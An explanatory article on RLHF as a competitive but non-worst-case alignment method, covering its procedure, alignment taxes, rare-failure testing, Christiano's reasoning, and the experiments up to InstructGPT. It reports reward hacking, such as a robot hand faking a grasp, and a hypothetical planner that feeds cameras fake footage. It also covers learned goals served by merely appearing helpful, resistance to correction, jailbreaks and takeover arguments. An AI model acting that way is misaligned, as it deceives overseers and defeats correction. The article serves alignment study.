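# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a competitive alignment baseline without worst-case guarantees

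## What human-feedback training is, and what "competitive" and "worst-case" mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs, a separate network learns to predict their picks, and the system then trains to produce outputs that this network scores highly. The method took its present form in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots, and researchers applied it to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, in 2019. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

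Paul Christiano, who helped start this work at OpenAI, proposed RLHF as a competitive method, meaning that it would produce systems nearly as capable and as cheap as the best that could be built without regard to safety. He expected it to fail in some situations, perhaps badly, and did not present it as safe in the worst case. He meant it as a baseline, a simple method that researchers would do first so that they could build harder methods on it and compare them against it. People still disagree about whether starting there was wise. Some critics argue that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable, and others that it drew effort away from the robustness it lacks. Assessing either criticism requires knowing what the method does and how strict the "competitive" and "worst-case" standards are.

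### The procedure

After its first training, a language model predicts text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of a large untuned model that received the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. That is fine as a prediction of web text but poor as an answer. Nobody knows how to write "a good answer" as a formula that a computer could maximize, but people can usually recognize one. Lambert gives two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, which a reader can choose between in a few seconds. One describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around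 and came home safely.

The recipe that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3 was turned into a family of models called InstructGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant. But writing a demonstration takes longer than comparing two responses, and a model that only copies demonstrations never learns which of two passable answers is better.

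For the second step the contractors (the paper calls them labelers) ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gives from 6 to 36 pairs, and they did this for some 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. A formula ties the numbers to the choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

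P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the model gives each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler chose. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward was higher by 1, and 1.31 if it was lower by 1. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations score zero on average.

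Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy, so the reward model's score does capture something that people share. But it is still an estimate of what a few dozen contractors would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to broader human values.

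The third step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy slightly towards responses that score well. InstructGPT was trained this way on about 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels because the reward model's scores replace the labelers' judgments in this step.

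That substitution is where the danger lies. The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will come upon text that scores well and reads badly. Researchers call this overoptimization: the measured score keeps rising while true quality falls. To hold it in check they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, so that training maximizes

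E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The policy is π, and π_ref is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response, that difference is log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty on that response is 0.23, so the change is worth making only if the response's reward is at least 0.23 higher than that of responses whose probability stayed the same. With β at zero, training would maximize the reward alone, and with β very large, the policy would hardly change.

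Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy. They have also changed the method considerably since 2022. Direct preference optimization, which became popular in 2024, trains the policy directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Lambert says it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. Much of the "human" feedback now comes from other AI systems. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass its tests, developers train on the result of the check instead of a learned reward. Most of the growth in computing has gone to this kind of training. Lambert says developers still use human preferences, though work on them is advancing more slowly and gets less of the industry's attention.

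### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

A safe AI system is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) gives the example of doing nothing, which carries no direct risk but also changes nothing. He therefore asks two questions about safety and two about competitiveness. The safety questions are whether we would like a system that pursued its training objective, and whether training actually produces such a system. The competitiveness questions concern the training process and the finished system. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the training without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

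A proposal can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Reinforcement learning in elaborate simulated worlds, built to reward honesty and cooperation, might produce a capable system but cost too much to run. Hubinger also considers a system that learns to imitate a huge tree of people consulting one another. It may be affordable to train, but it would not be capable enough if some problems can only be solved by a flash of insight that no such tree of people would have.

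Two months earlier, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had proposed dividing competitiveness into performance, cost and date. Date matters far more in some futures than in others. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain control of everything, a project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI takes over the economy over decades, a 100-day delay is trivial, and the outcome depends on performance and cost.

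The shortfall is usually called an alignment tax, meaning the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Wiktionary traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, describes three kinds of tax that roughly match Kokotajlo's list and gives figures for them. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike would measure it by the extra computing needed to regain that ability, so if the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%. Development taxes cover researchers, labelers and computing, and his rough guess is that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The third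 tax is delay. The whole pipeline took OpenAI about nine months the first time, and about three once the code and data existed.

The alignment tax can also be negative. InstructGPT's was positive on some measures and negative on others. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. But Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, which would have given even a firm that cared nothing for safety a reason to adopt it.

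How large a tax is acceptable depends on who is competing. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. For AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete in a market, he could imagine accepting a tax of ten or even a hundred times. He also says taxes need to be low only if common alignment standards aren't enforced. If they were enforced, every firm would face the same tax and none would lose customers because of it. The case for insisting on competitive methods therefore depends partly on a political forecast, and someone who expects strong regulation has less reason to insist on them.

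### Average case and worst case

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on a different set of examples from the ones they trained it on. As DeepMind (2019) points out, this measures average-case performance, which is how well the system does over typical inputs, with rare failures averaged in. A worst-case guarantee is a justified claim that the system will not fail catastrophically on any input it may receive, however unusual, though it may still make ordinary mistakes.

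A system that makes a million decisions a day and fails once in every 100,000 fails ten times a day. If each failure costs a dollar, the daily loss is ten dollars, and hardly anyone would have an engineer spend a week fixing it. If one of the ten failures is irreversible, such as wiping the only copy of a hospital's records, the same average success rate of 99.999% is intolerable.

RLHF targets average rather than worst-case performance because it maximizes an expected value. Suppose ordinary responses score about 1, and one response in a million does something terrible and scores −100. Eliminating that response would raise the average by about 0.0001, far less than the usual variation in scores. The response would also have to appear during training, and the chance of that in a single pass over 31,000 prompts is about 3%. Even then, the reward model would have to correctly give it a low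 score.

Average performance is all that counts in the settings that *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes. The stakes are low when no small number of decisions makes much difference by itself, so only behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain matters. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. This is a strong condition, which requires, for instance, that no AI system can corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people. Even when the condition holds, Christiano notes, a system could still cause harm through many small steps, none of which people understand well enough to rate poorly.

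Outside such settings, a developer needs evidence about rare failures, and gathering it through testing is slow. If the true failure rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure would be (1 − 0.000001)^n, which drops to 5% when n reaches about three million. A tester therefore needs about three million tests in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. That is only three days' traffic for the system above, but a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about one failure a day. To bring the chance of any failure in a year of use down to 5%, the rate would have to be under about one in seven billion. Showing that with the same confidence would take more than 20 billion tests without a failure, or over fifty years of the system's traffic.

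Counting failures therefore cannot measure the probability of very rare ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that with n samples, anything much rarer than one in n almost always shows up as zero, so a probability of one in 10^10 looks the same as one in 10^20. It studies ways to do better than counting in a deliberately small setting, where the goal is to estimate the chance that a model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token when the input tokens are drawn independently. That is still far from estimating how often a system would wipe a database.

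Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made more progress with whole behaviours. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce something harmful, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries rises, and by extending the trend they could predict failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. This is valuable to a company about to release a model, but the forecast extrapolates only to more queries of the same sort.

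Passing any number of tests on familiar kinds of input does not guarantee good behaviour on new kinds, and a system in use will receive some. A difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called distributional shift. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and three million tests in English without a failure would put no limit on what the model does in Swahili. Good behaviour may carry over, but this is not guaranteed. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages despite having seen very few. Other new inputs come from people trying to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its restrictions. It might be absent from a billion ordinary requests, then arrive a thousand times in an afternoon after someone posts it online. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the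 evidence in 2023, RLHF had not made models robust to such attacks.

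## 2015 to 2018: the standard Paul Christiano set and why he began below it

In February 2017 Christiano wrote that he wanted an alignment method to be secure, competitive and scalable. He thought most research programmes were very unlikely to produce such a method. In the same text he said that learning from human judgments did not yet meet any of the three criteria, and that he was working on a project in that area. OpenAI announced its first results with human feedback four months later.

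### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano wanted alignment methods that would hold up even if nature behaved like an adversary. Tests alone cannot establish that, so a secure method needs an argument for why it works. People often try software to see whether it works well enough, but he thought this was a bad way to do alignment research at that stage, because software that works well enough in ordinary use often breaks when someone attacks it. He hoped that a system would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people still physically controlled the hardware and the training. Researchers call that kind of failure malign, as opposed to a failure of competence. He did not ask for good answers to every input, which no system can give.

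Christiano had several reasons for being so strict. Having to give an actual argument makes it harder to look at an uncertain future and wrongly decide that a method will probably turn out all right. AI progress might also speed up, leaving little time to find and fix faults in systems already in use. He also worried about attackers, though less about human hackers than about a future in which an attack costs only money, which attackers can earn by attacking. If almost all software contained machine learning that an attacker could fool, almost no software would be secure.

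By competitive, Christiano meant that the alignment tax should ideally be close to zero. An aligned system would need no special engineering for each field and little extra data or computing, and its designers could use whatever techniques worked best. His more exact test was that the extra resources needed for alignment should grow more slowly than the system's own resources, so that they fall towards zero as a percentage of them. For example, if the extra resources grow with the square root of the system's own, a system that uses 100 units needs 10 more for alignment, or 10%, while one that uses a million needs 1,000 more, or 0.1%. A method that always adds 10% fails this test, although many developers might accept it.

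His main reason for this demand was political. A developer who adopts a less efficient method alone falls behind, so by default the most efficient systems come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could change that, but he thought it would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, since a cautious country might fear that a reckless one would overtake it. He did expect society to give up some efficiency for alignment, but he wanted the loss to be small because a large one makes agreement more difficult. Christiano (2017) makes the same point in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from that January, by pairing a "benchmark AI" with an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient. If researchers cannot build the counterpart, a legal and political problem remains, and its difficulty depends on how close they came. In a 2018 interview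 with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. He then softened this, saying that without the pressure people would still want to get richer quickly, and the problem might be about a third as large.

He also thought the demand helped researchers be honest with themselves. A proposal that forbids developers to use some technique is clearly not competitive in general, but nobody can say how much of a disadvantage the ban will be once the technique has matured.

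A method is scalable if it works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Hand-written reward functions probably fail this test. So does a learned reward that stays fixed while the system improves, because a sufficiently sophisticated system is likely to exploit its errors. Methods that do not scale need new repairs after each advance in AI, and if AI systems take over much of AI research, the advances may come faster than the repairs. Christiano argued that people who expect more computing to make alignment easier should be able to explain how, and that a precise enough explanation would itself be a proposal for a scalable method.

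When Christiano republished the text in January 2019, a commenter objected that the demands were very hard to meet and did not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. The commenter argued that researchers might try for years to build a system they knew to be robust without succeeding or finding a fundamental reason why they couldn't. Meanwhile, the systems people trained might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, in which case most of the research would have been useless. The commenter doubted that conceptual thinking would often uncover such a reason, but acknowledged a few examples where it had been very important.

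Christiano had already given his reasons for setting such a high standard. He saw no fundamental obstacle and thought it very hard to say in advance what is impossible, so he believed there was a significant chance that researchers could meet or nearly meet the demands. If there was an obstacle, understanding it in detail would show researchers which demand to relax and help institutions prepare for AI that is only imperfectly aligned. This is a good answer if the search ends in success or a clear proof of impossibility, but the commenter was worried about a search that ends in neither. In that case, Christiano's only remaining argument is that a strict standard leads to better research along the way.

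### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano liked to keep a particular dangerous design in mind, so he could work out how it would cause trouble and look for a safer version. He called such designs benchmarks, because aligned AI would have to compete with them. In March 2018 he described a benchmark that learns its goal from human scores.

The design has three parts, which train at the same time. The first is a generative model, which learns to predict what the system will observe after a sequence of actions. The second is a reward function, which learns to predict the scores people give to action sequences and their predicted observations. People score the sequences that the system currently rates as most promising. The third part chooses the actions, using roughly the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In AlphaZero, a policy proposes moves, a value function estimates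 how well things will go from a given position, and a search explores many possible continuations. The policy then learns to predict the move that the search found best. In Christiano's design, the generative model replaces the rules of the game in determining what follows an action, and the predicted human score replaces the game's result in determining whether the action was good. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks such a system could plausibly outcompete humanity decisively.

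The search looks for plans that people will score highly, and a plan can look good without being good. Suppose the system has to protect a warehouse, and people judge its plans by the camera footage they expect to see. A plan that stops thieves would score well, but so would one that feeds the cameras a recording of full shelves. Faking the footage may well be easier, because there are far fewer constraints on what reaches a sensor than on what happens in the world. A person who understood every step could reject such a plan, but as the system improves, people can no longer follow its reasoning and can judge only whether the predicted results look right. Even a system of human ability could hide what it was doing, for example by having an outside attacker corrupt the sensor.

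Christiano thought that better instructions to the people giving the scores would not solve this. They could be told to reward plans that keep humans in control, but they can only tell whether humans seem to be in control and feel that they are. Rewarding outcomes that are really good would require them to judge the state of the whole world in a distant and unfamiliar future. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) had already described a harmless case of the same fault, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

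Even if the scores were perfect, the system could learn the wrong goals. Training favours networks that do well on the inputs they have met so far, and a very large number of networks could do so while pursuing something people don't want. Christiano expected the system to pick up a complicated mixture of habits and goals that correlate with good scores, much as humans developed many goals although evolution selected them only for reproductive success. Further training would then reward the system for understanding more exactly what people want. He expected that it would partly come to want the same things and partly learn that appearing helpful served the goals it already had.

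Such a system behaves well as long as its inputs resemble those in training. Under distributional shift, the wrong goals may begin to guide it, and it will then plan to achieve them. Many copies might fail together for the same reason. If by then they had important responsibilities, or were much more intelligent than unaided humans, people might be unable to recover. He called this a complicated question and thought experience with deep learning tended to support his view.

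The reward function can go wrong in a similar way. It may accurately predict people's scores on everything they have rated and still give a very high score to some terrible outcome that never came up. Image classifiers were known to make bizarre mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and these had proved hard to correct. The system needs a good deal of control over what it observes to reach the worst of these inputs, so the errors it exploits will tend to be ones it can reach only after gaining influence over its surroundings. Christiano was less pessimistic about this fault because people can rate the problematic cases and add them to the training data. The problem becomes serious if the reward function is really hard to fix. DeepMind, which ran the 2017 experiment jointly with OpenAI, had seen a mild version in the game Pong. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through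 human feedback* that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward predictor overestimated the reward in situations nobody had rated, and the agent hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

In this text, training on human scores is part of the dangerous design that aligned AI has to match. Christiano thought his own research had a chance of producing a system that was nearly as good and did nothing terrible. That would require ways to make the system reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge what they could not judge alone. It would also require a definition of the "bad behaviour" to be eliminated, which he did not yet have. His leading candidate was incorrigibility, roughly a disposition to resist correction by people.

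### His work at OpenAI

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He gave a much fuller account of those years in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023.

Christiano first wrote about the subject in 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI, he considered an experiment in which a program would supply the judgments instead of people. It would have shown whether a system can learn from as little feedback as people can practically give, but a model trained on made-up preferences would have been of no use to a customer. The plan suggests that he was pursuing a research question rather than a product. Dario Amodei, then his manager and now the head of Anthropic, convinced him that it would be more compelling to go straight to human feedback.

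He meant to move on to language models by the first half of 2018 and to have a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. Both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, the kind of network used for language models before the transformer, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

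Geoffrey Irving led the first successful work on language models. He joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it through debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the domain to study. Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and worked on a follow-up paper that made the method look ready for use in products. The work of applying it moved to a separate team, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over. InstructGPT appeared in 2022.

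### The reasons he gave in 2023

Christiano begins his reasons with views he says he has held since 2015. In his view, the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the system on those judgments. The alternative he has in mind is to write human values, or a notion such as low impact, as a formula. He expected simple versions of the training approach to run into difficulties, and thought they might be totally unworkable, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

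Christiano says that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. They therefore had no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. A researcher who wanted to study the problems with human feedback first had to show that the method could work.

The harder methods also depend on it. In recursive reward modeling, AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next system. Both this method and debate require a reward learned from an expensive judge, so nobody could build either before the simple version worked. Christiano adds that turning theory into working systems is valuable for its own sake. He mentions a long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often dismisses plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks some of these plans are not much more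 complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the people rating outputs, and that engineers can get complicated things to work if they proceed in small steps.

His remaining argument is that building RLHF produces evidence. It is hard to interest people in a problem that RLHF wouldn't solve when nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Researchers can make reasonable arguments about how RLHF will eventually fail, but he believes they learn more by building it and watching. He thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. Some older alignment research was needed only if RLHF required too much human feedback, so finding out whether it did would show which of that research was worth continuing.

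### What he wrote at the time

These recollections date from 2023, when RLHF was already famous and people were criticising him for it. His earlier writing supports some of the recollections better than others.

Christiano knew that human feedback was not enough. In February 2017 he divided alignment research into three problems: making systems reliable on unfamiliar inputs, learning objectives from human judgment, and extending human judgment to questions that people cannot assess. His example of the third was city planning. People could train a system to produce plans that sound good to them, but nobody knew how to train it to plan better than people can without spending billions of dollars to build what it proposed. He said he had a project under way on learning from human judgment, which he thought was much closer to working than reliability was. The February text can show what he expected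 before the 2017 results came out, unlike his description of his benchmark, which he wrote nine months after them.

By then, Christiano also saw human feedback as one component of a more ambitious plan. The January 2017 slides outline a procedure in which an expert first trains a weak agent, and expert feedback is one of three ways to do this. The agent and the expert then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. These are steps in an algorithm, so their order doesn't show which research he thought should come first. The slides list "robust learning" among the problems still to solve. Others had a similar idea at the time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed to learn a reward from a user's feedback and then apply the same technique recursively.

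The best evidence about the order of research is an undated essay by Christiano on the website Arbital. *Efficient feedback* treats as future work much of what researchers did in 2017. In his example, a question-answering system trained on answers that people wrote learns to answer as a person would, even where it could do better, and may guess where it should admit ignorance. People could score the system's own answers instead, but they would have to keep scoring as it changed, which is expensive. He therefore suggests training an evaluator to predict the scores and using it to train the system. He also considers having people compare answers, since comparisons still make sense as the answers improve, whereas scores would need constant adjustment. OpenAI later used a method close to this for InstructGPT.

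In that essay he gives two motives for making feedback cheaper. First, it would make methods with a lot of human involvement more viable, and he thought these tended to be safer. Second, the cost of feedback was already a serious obstacle to research on many aspects of the problem, so reducing it would let researchers study scalable methods straight away. The second motive is nearly the same as the 2023 argument. He was still making the point in public in January 2017. Krakovna (2017) summarised his contribution in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* as a proposal to rely less on human input by using semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

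In another early essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano says he had once expected that training by humans could only give a sophisticated AI helpful hints, and could not define correct behaviour for it. He changed his mind because of a scheme in which people rate a random sample of the system's decisions, chosen only after the system has made them. The system can't tell which decisions people will rate, so it can't behave noticeably better on those than on the rest. This gives a strong guarantee about typical behaviour but much less protection against a single disaster, because if people rate one decision in a hundred, a disastrous one has a 99% chance of going unrated.

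His claim that most researchers thought human feedback impractical is harder to check, because it rests on his memory of conversations. His early essay does say that existing techniques were not yet good enough. But other researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and OpenAI presented the 2017 work as scaling up an earlier approach. Many researchers may have doubted that the approach would work on large problems, but not everyone had dismissed it.

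The argument from evidence has the least support in Christiano's early texts, and one of them seems to conflict with it. In February 2017 he called trying things out and seeing what happens a bad way to do alignment research. In 2023 he wrote that most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that people learn more from building a system than from arguing about it. These views are compatible if the strict standard applies to the finished method and the experiments are for learning about its parts. In 2017 he thought practical and theoretical research both had a place, and he had no strong view about their relative value. But he did not yet argue that the failures of a simple system were a reason to build it, as he later would.

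### Other people's reasons

Christiano's colleagues did not all want human feedback for the same purpose. In OpenAI's 2017 announcement, he, Amodei and Alex Ray gave a simpler reason than any of his own. They argued that people who write goals for AI systems by hand get them slightly wrong, which can be dangerous, and that human feedback removes the need to write them. They called the work a step towards safe AI and did not mention a baseline or amplification. Leike and colleagues emphasised that people with no technical training could teach a system a complex goal, and could notice and correct bad behaviour as it learned.

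In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argued that training powerful AI on human feedback alone would probably end with AI taking control from people. She was then asked why safety researchers had worked on human feedback at all. She said that many of them, certainly including Christiano, agreed with her argument, and that as she understood it, they had three broad reasons for the work. Some wanted to draw AI companies away from a worse approach, which was to train a system on automatic rewards, such as winning games or predicting text, and wait for it to become clever enough to be helpful. They also needed human feedback to work well before they could test debate and similar methods, and they wanted a realistic baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

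Cotra is summarizing second-hand and does not say who held which view. The need to get human feedback working first is plainly Christiano's argument. The wish to move companies away from automatic rewards resembles the first motive in his early essay, but he did not list it among his reasons in 2023.

The reasons also differ in how much work they justify. A baseline has to be good enough for a fair comparison, and polishing it beyond that mostly benefits products. Cotra guessed that safety researchers had reached that point by 2022 and should not spend much more time on plain human feedback, such as finding ways to make it need less data. In January 2023, Christiano was still enthusiastic about what he called straightforward improvements: better feedback from people and AI working together, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains it on them. He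 added that RLHF research does not automatically count as alignment research and needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

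## 2017 to 2022: the experiments that made human feedback practical, and what it cost

Many of the doubts Christiano met before 2017 were about how much human labour learning from human feedback would require. A deep reinforcement learning system may practise for thousands of hours before it plays a video game well, and it is impractical to have a person score all of that. In four papers, the first written jointly with DeepMind, OpenAI reduced the labour required and extended the method from video games to a commercial language model in under five years. The results also made it possible to measure competitiveness, which people could previously only argue about.

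### Games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked whether a system could learn a task from a practical number of human judgments without seeing the task's score. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice took 3 to 5 seconds. The system continued training while the contractors worked, and the researchers kept sending them clips of its latest behaviour.

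The reward model predicted people's choices with the formula OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, except that it added up the predicted rewards for each moment of a clip, and the researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of a choice always lies between 5% and 95%, however large the reward gap, so one careless click can add at most about 3 to the loss. To save labels, the researchers also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

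On eight simulated robot tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to nearly match one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, it was given 5,500 comparisons and improved substantially on most of them, but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. A system that explores at random rarely overtakes, so it learns little from the true score. In Qbert the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

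The researchers also taught behaviours that nobody had a reward formula for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that training on an Atari game took about $25 of computing and five hours of labour, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. Because labour and computing cost about the same, reducing the number of labels further would have saved little. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so small differences between games are unreliable. The main finding doesn't depend on such differences, because learning directly from people would have taken roughly a thousand times as much of their time.

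### Summaries that people liked for the wrong reason

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then applied human feedback to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They had it continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and summarize news articles or Reddit posts. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

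Training a model to write in a given style took relatively few human choices. Labelers preferred the happy continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement over 5,000. The researchers also trained a model on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, learned from product reviews, but labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

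For summaries, the team collected 60,000 choices. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, though they learned to skip greetings and other preambles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. But they slightly preferred the output of a simple program that returns the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries.

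A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying models were accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, since it often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, but that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labelers were mainly checking whether the summary matched the source, which is quick, and that the researchers had failed to notice this in time. When choosing among four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only about 40%, where chance would give 25%. Better reinforcement learning would not have fixed this,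 because the models had learned quite well what the labelers rewarded.

During the same project, a bug introduced while tidying the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model kept writing fluent English as it was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

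Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts to test whether better human judgments would produce better summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had retrained the reward model continually as new comparisons arrived, which left little time to catch poor labelers. Stiennon's team instead collected comparisons in large batches, trained labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often they agreed with the researchers. Labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs of summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

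The team gathered 64,832 comparisons and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries won 43%. The human-feedback models also did well on news articles, although they had never trained on news summaries. People tend to prefer longer summaries because they cover more, and length explained about a third of the gap between human feedback and imitation in models with 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, people still preferred the larger human-feedback model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

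The method now required a lot of computing and labor in absolute terms. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, compared with about one for a single Atari game. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, which is nearly two minutes each even if the total was only two thousand hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers also write an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. Their results therefore show that human feedback works better than imitating summaries written by Reddit users, but not that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than careful demonstrations.

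### From one task to whatever customers ask

With InstructGPT, OpenAI dropped the restriction to a single task. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers, who asked for stories, advertisements, lists of ideas and rewritten letters. The labelers' rankings yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs of responses, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily and carry less information than the same number of separate judgments.

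Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt containing examples of good answers. Labelers also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, and this result best shows the value of the method. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data had much the same preferences.

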